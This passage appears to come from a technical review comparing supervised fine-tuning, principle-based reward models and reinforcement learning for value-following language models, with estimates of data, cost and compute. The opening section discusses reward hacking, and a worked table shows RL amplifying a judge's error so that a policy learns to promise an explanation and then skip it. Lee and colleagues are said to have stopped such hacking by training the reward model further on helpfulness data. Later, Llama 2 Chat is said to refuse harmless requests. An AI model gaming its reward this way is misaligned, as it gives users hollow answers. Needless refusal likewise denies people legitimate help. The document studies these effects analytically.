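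To fix the problem, Lee and colleagues trained the reward model further on general helpfulness data. Nearly three quarters came from Anthropic's published human preferences, and the rest came from two other public datasets. They report that this prevented the hacking, but they give no measurements. The remedy makes sense, since people comparing answers for helpfulness have little reason to prefer one that restates instructions. But helpfulness data also teach the reward model about general quality, $q$, and if $q$ comes to outweigh fit, the reward model will stop changing its ranking when the system message changes. The same reward model improved Janus's answers in best-of-64 sampling, so it was still of some use for steering, but nobody has tested it on the same answers under different system messages.

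### Copied errors and amplified errors

Fine-tuning on demonstrations has these problems too, because the student model learns the teacher model's mistakes. The teacher and the judge are often similar language models, and may misinterpret the same values.

However, a student that imitates its teacher perfectly makes each mistake as often as the teacher does, while reinforcement learning can make a rare mistake common if the judge scores it highly. In the earlier formula for a policy shown the principle, an answer's probability grows with $\exp(r/\beta)$, so this effect gets stronger as the drift penalty $\beta$ shrinks.

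Suppose a policy responds to the beginner's message by explaining the idea first 50% of the time and opening with code 49% of the time. In the remaining 1%, it promises to explain the idea but then opens with code. The judge scores these answers 0.8, 0 and 1.0 respectively, so its only mistake is rating the empty promise slightly too high. The last three rows follow from the formula.

| Training | Explains the idea first | Opens with code | Promises, then opens with code |
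|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Imitating a teacher that is right 75% of the time | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.1$ | 87% | under 0.1% | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.05$ | 48% | under 0.1% | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 99.8% |

An imperfect judge produces a better policy than the imperfect teacher does if the drift penalty is strong, but under a weak penalty the judge's single mistake dominates the policy's behavior. Best-of-N sampling is safer because, with 16 samples, the empty promise would appear, and so could be selected, at most 15% of the time.

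Errors in demonstrations are also easier to find before training, since developers can read a sample of the data or filter it. A flaw in a reward model may stay hidden until the policy starts to exploit it.

Ma and colleagues' experiments show how much optimization pressure matters. They used six reward models to guide a small Qwen policy, first by choosing the best of 16 answers and then by reinforcement learning without a drift penalty. A larger model graded the results from 0 to 1 using each user's criteria, which the reward models had not seen. The untrained policy averaged 0.136. This baseline and the accuracy figures are averages over the benchmark's three subjects.

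| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

All six reward models improved the policy when they only chose among its answers. Under reinforcement learning, two produced much larger gains and two made the policy worse than it was without training.

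InternLM2 1.8B, in the bottom row, was barely better than chance on the benchmark but trained the second-best policy. This counts against the idea that a policy learns only as well as its judge can recognise good answers. Ma and colleagues stress that their benchmark predicts the reinforcement-learning results better than earlier benchmarks do, but the rank correlation is only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Accuracy on fixed pairs does not measure how a judge scores the answers that a particular policy writes. *RewardAnything* cites research on one aspect of this, the spread of a judge's scores.

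## What each method needs in data and compute

Sun and colleagues needed people to write only 6 example answers and 31 principles for SALMON, and Janus also needed little human writing. The two methods differ more in how much text other models had to write and how much compute training took.

| | Janus (SFT) | SALMON | VerIH | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 65,653 requests, each with three system messages | About 150,000, plus 7,500 maths problems for RL | 7,192 pairs of system message and request | 3,072 goals for 384 texts |
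| Written answers | 196,956, by GPT-4 Turbo | 6 by people, the rest by the model itself | None | None |
| Stronger model | GPT-4 Turbo | None | Claude Sonnet 4, to rewrite half the requests | None |
| Preference labels | None | 320,000 from public datasets, plus the model's own on 9,800 prompts | None | None |
| Scorer | None | Reward model that reads principles | Programs | Two formulas |
| Values or principles written by people | 107 seed values, 50 sample system messages | 31 principles | Constraints from an existing dataset | Two text qualities |
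| Amount of training | 4 passes | 20–50 RL steps for each custom set of principles | 12 passes, 600 steps | 64 answers sampled per goal, 16 kept |
| Hardware | Four A100 GPUs, about a day | Compressed models, to fit on one GPU | Four H100 GPUs, 12–18 hours | Not reported |

SALMON's count of 31 omits the principles, ordinary and negated, that trained the reward model.

The two projects without a learned judge needed the least data because they used programs and formulas for scoring, but their models still generated many answers during training. A single pass over Chang and colleagues' goals yields 196,608 sampled answers, almost exactly as many as GPT-4 Turbo wrote for Janus. In VerIH, the model wrote about 307,000 answers over 600 steps of 128 prompts, or about four per prompt. Those steps roughly match the reported 12 passes over the dataset.

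### The teacher's bill

Lee and colleagues called GPT-4 Turbo three times per example, or about 591,000 times in all. The cost estimate below assumes prices of $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. Its token counts are guesses based on the length of the prompts and sample answers.

| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost for 197,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of values | 900 | 300 | $3,500 |
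| System message | 1,000 | 150 | $2,900 |
| Answer | 300 | 500 | $3,500 |
| Total | 2,200 | 950 | About $10,000 |

Halving or doubling the token counts would change the total to $5,000 or $20,000. A day on four A100s costs about $190 if each GPU rents for $2 an hour, so the data probably cost about fifty times as much as one training run. For each model tested, GPT-4 Turbo graded 921 test items on four rubrics, three times each, for a total of 11,052 calls. At the same prices, this grading costs roughly $240 per model.

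Reinforcement learning would still incur most of this cost. A policy needs varied system messages to practise on however it is trained, so the first two calls, which account for $6,400 of the total, would still be necessary. Only the written answers would become unnecessary, but the policy's own answers would need scores. If GPT-4 Turbo scored four answers to each of 66,000 prompts, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100 each time, scoring would cost about $3,400, nearly the same as writing the demonstrations. Another pass would need new scores because the policy's answers would have changed, while trainers can reuse demonstrations without paying for them again.

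A local reward model avoids those fees, but Lee and colleagues' still depended on the teacher's answers because it started from a copy of Janus that had already trained on all 197,000 demonstrations. Having open models write the messages and demonstrations, as Jeong and colleagues did, also reduces the expense.

### What three times the data bought

Lee and colleagues tested whether all these examples were necessary by training separate models with one, two or three system messages per request. The columns in the last row of their table for this experiment appear to be shifted, so the figures below for 66,000 and 197,000 examples come from the main results. The five middle columns correspond to the parts of the Janus test.

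| Examples | AlpacaEval | FLASK | Koala | MT-Bench | Self-Instruct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66,000 | 4.41 | 4.02 | 4.36 | 4.08 | 4.03 | 4.14 |
| 132,000 | 4.42 | 4.05 | 4.39 | 4.10 | 4.01 | not reported |
| 197,000 | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.41 | 4.11 | 4.01 | 4.17 |

With more training data, the average score rises by only 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, with one training run per size, though scores on four of the five parts rise at each step and Lee and colleagues call the scaling effect evident. If every further tripling of the data added another 0.03, Janus would need six more triplings to match GPT-4 Turbo's 4.35. That would take about 144 million examples and cost around $7 million for the teacher model.

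A better base model helped much more than extra data. Tripling the data raised the plain average of the five parts by 0.02. Replacing Mistral 7B with Llama 3 8B raised it by 0.13, as did moving from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 13-billion-parameter one.

The test can't show that variety hardly matters, because the smallest dataset already had 66,000 different system messages, which may be far more than the model needed. A test starting from 1,000 would be more informative. The number of requests never changed, and models trained on the larger datasets also received more updates.

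The version trained with one message per request scored nearly as well, even though it could in principle have memorised each answer from the request alone. This may weaken the argument that repeating a request with different messages forces a model to read them. Perhaps the message helps predict an answer even when the request appears only once, or the Janus test may be too insensitive to steering to detect a difference.

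Two further experiments could separate these explanations. One would compare 197,000 different requests with one message each to 66,000 requests with three each. The other would keep the number of examples fixed and draw their messages from either 1,000 or 100,000 distinct values. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which the complexity of the examples mattered most for alignment, followed by their quality, while diversity had diminishing returns. That research covered instructions in general, so its findings may not apply to stated values.

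### Arithmetic for a 7-billion-parameter model

A common rule of thumb puts training at 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Reading a token takes 2 of them, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the weights takes 4. If each of the 197,000 examples has 800 tokens, including the message and the request, four passes cost

$$6 \times (7\times10^9) \times (197{,}000 \times 800 \times 4) \approx 2.6\times10^{19}.$$

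For reinforcement learning, assume 66,000 prompts with four answers of 600 tokens each, and a reward model as large as the policy. Each token then costs 2 operations to generate, 2 for the starting model's probabilities (which the drift penalty needs), 2 for the reward model and 6 for the update. One pass costs

$$12 \times (7\times10^9) \times (66{,}000 \times 4 \times 600) \approx 1.3\times10^{19}.$$

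Reinforcement learning uses half as much compute as SFT, mainly because it makes one pass instead of four. But for each prompt in a single pass, it uses six times as much. The second figure also leaves out prompt tokens. Adding 300 tokens to each answer for the system message and request would raise it to $2.0\times10^{19}$.

Small changes in the setup can reverse the order.

| Training | Operations |
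|---|---|
| SFT, one pass | $0.7\times10^{19}$ |
| SFT, four passes | $2.6\times10^{19}$ |
| SFT on a third of the data, then DPO for two passes | $2.1\times10^{19}$ |
| RL, one pass | $1.3\times10^{19}$ |
| RL, one pass, scored by a program | $1.1\times10^{19}$ |
| RL, four passes | $5.3\times10^{19}$ |
| RL, one pass, 2,000 tokens per answer including reasoning | $4.4\times10^{19}$ |
| RL, four passes with reasoning | $18\times10^{19}$ |
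| RL, one pass, 64 answers per prompt | $21\times10^{19}$ |

The third row follows Lee and colleagues' recipe for their DPO model. By this estimate, the DPO model took about a fifth less compute than Janus 7B and scored slightly higher, which is a modest practical reason to combine the methods.

The SFT estimate helps to interpret Lee and colleagues' statement that each run took about a day "in terms of GPU time". An A100 can perform at most about $2.7\times10^{19}$ operations in a day, so a single GPU would have had to run at an unrealistic 98% of its peak. Four would each have run at about 25% of peak. The one-day figure is rough, because Lee and colleagues give the same time for ORPO, whose single pass needs only a sixth as many operations.

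### Why generating answers takes so long

During SFT, the answer is already written, so the GPU can process all its tokens at once. During reinforcement learning, the policy has to generate the answer one token at a time, and the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory for each token. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. If an A100 reads 2,000 gigabytes a second, each token takes at least 7 milliseconds, though the arithmetic alone would take only about 0.05 milliseconds. Generating a 600-token answer therefore takes more than four seconds, while updating the model on it could in theory take less than a tenth of a second.

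Generating many answers in one batch is more efficient because each read of the model's weights serves all of them. But answers differ in length, and in a simple setup the update has to wait for the longest one. Reasoning makes this worse because it adds tokens and often makes the lengths more uneven.

As a rough check, training an 8-billion-parameter model for VerIH took about $2.5\times10^{19}$ operations if its answers averaged 1,000 tokens, which is close to the estimate for Janus. Four H100s running for 12 to 18 hours would then have averaged 10–14% of their peak speed, around half the rate for Janus. That gap would mostly disappear if every answer had reached the 2,048-token limit. Zheng and colleagues also give the 12-to-18-hour range for models of different sizes, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

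Generation accounts for a sixth of the operations in the basic estimate above, but sampling more answers than are used for updates raises that share. Chang and colleagues generated 64 answers per prompt and updated on only 16, so by the same rule generation took about half of the operations.

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that memory, more than computing speed, is often the main limit on fine-tuning. In SFT, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model and their updates take 28 gigabytes. A standard optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights) would add 56, for a total of 84 gigabytes, which is more than one 80-gigabyte A100 GPU can hold. Lee and colleagues used a compressed optimiser that adds about 14.

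Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model may need four models: the policy, its starting version, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. For SALMON, each would have taken 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but Sun and colleagues fit all four on one GPU by compressing the weights and training only small adapters. VerIH and the method from Chang and colleagues use neither a reward model nor a value model.

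Some methods also need more compute each time the model is used. Lee and colleagues needed about ten minutes to answer 1,000 requests on four smaller GPUs. If time grows in proportion to the number of samples, best-of-64 sampling would take nearly eleven hours for the same requests. After a little over 2,000 requests, the extra generation would have taken longer than the day of DPO training that brings much of the same benefit. VerIH's models also use extra tokens to reason before every answer. Zheng and colleagues made Qwen3-8B reason for longer by blocking its first attempts to stop, but this used more compute without significantly improving its handling of conflicting instructions.

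### The price of one more value

Ideally, the user states a new value and the model follows it without further training. The model needs more training when that fails, for example when a small model keeps opening with code however the developer words a system message asking for the idea first.

With SFT, the developer needs new demonstrations. At the earlier estimate of five cents each, 5,000 would cost $250. Four passes over them would take about $7\times10^{17}$ operations, or two to three hours on one A100 at Janus's speed. If no available model can demonstrate the value, people would have to write the answers, and the same 5,000 would cost $50,000 at an assumed $10 each.

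With a reward model that takes principles as input, the developer writes a sentence and trains the policy again. One pass over 2,000 prompts, the number used to train RewardAnything's policy, would take about $4\times10^{17}$ operations under the assumptions above. The two methods therefore need similar amounts of compute, but this one doesn't require the developer to produce demonstrations. For example, Llama 2 Chat often refused harmless requests, so Sun and colleagues removed the safety principles from their list and trained the model for 100 steps. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95, but MT-Bench measures general chat quality and doesn't show how far the refusals fell.

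A new principle can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. When Sun and colleagues trained models on separate sets of helpful, harmless and honest principles, accuracy on a fourth test category, for other questions, fell from 88% to 77% under both the helpful and the harmless set, after at most 50 steps. A developer therefore has to retest the whole model and use some labelled answers to check that the reward model applies the new principle correctly. If the scorer is a program, the new value needs a new program, and there may be no good way to write one for a quality such as warmth.

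Which method needs fewer resources also depends on how often the policy already gets the value right. If one answer in 100 explains the idea first, four samples include a good one for about 4% of prompts, and 64 samples do so for 47%. If the rate is one in 1,000, four answers to each of 2,000 prompts would contain about eight good ones. Sixty-four answers per prompt would contain about 128, but generating them would take sixteen times the compute. A few hundred demonstrations would probably get the policy started with fewer resources.
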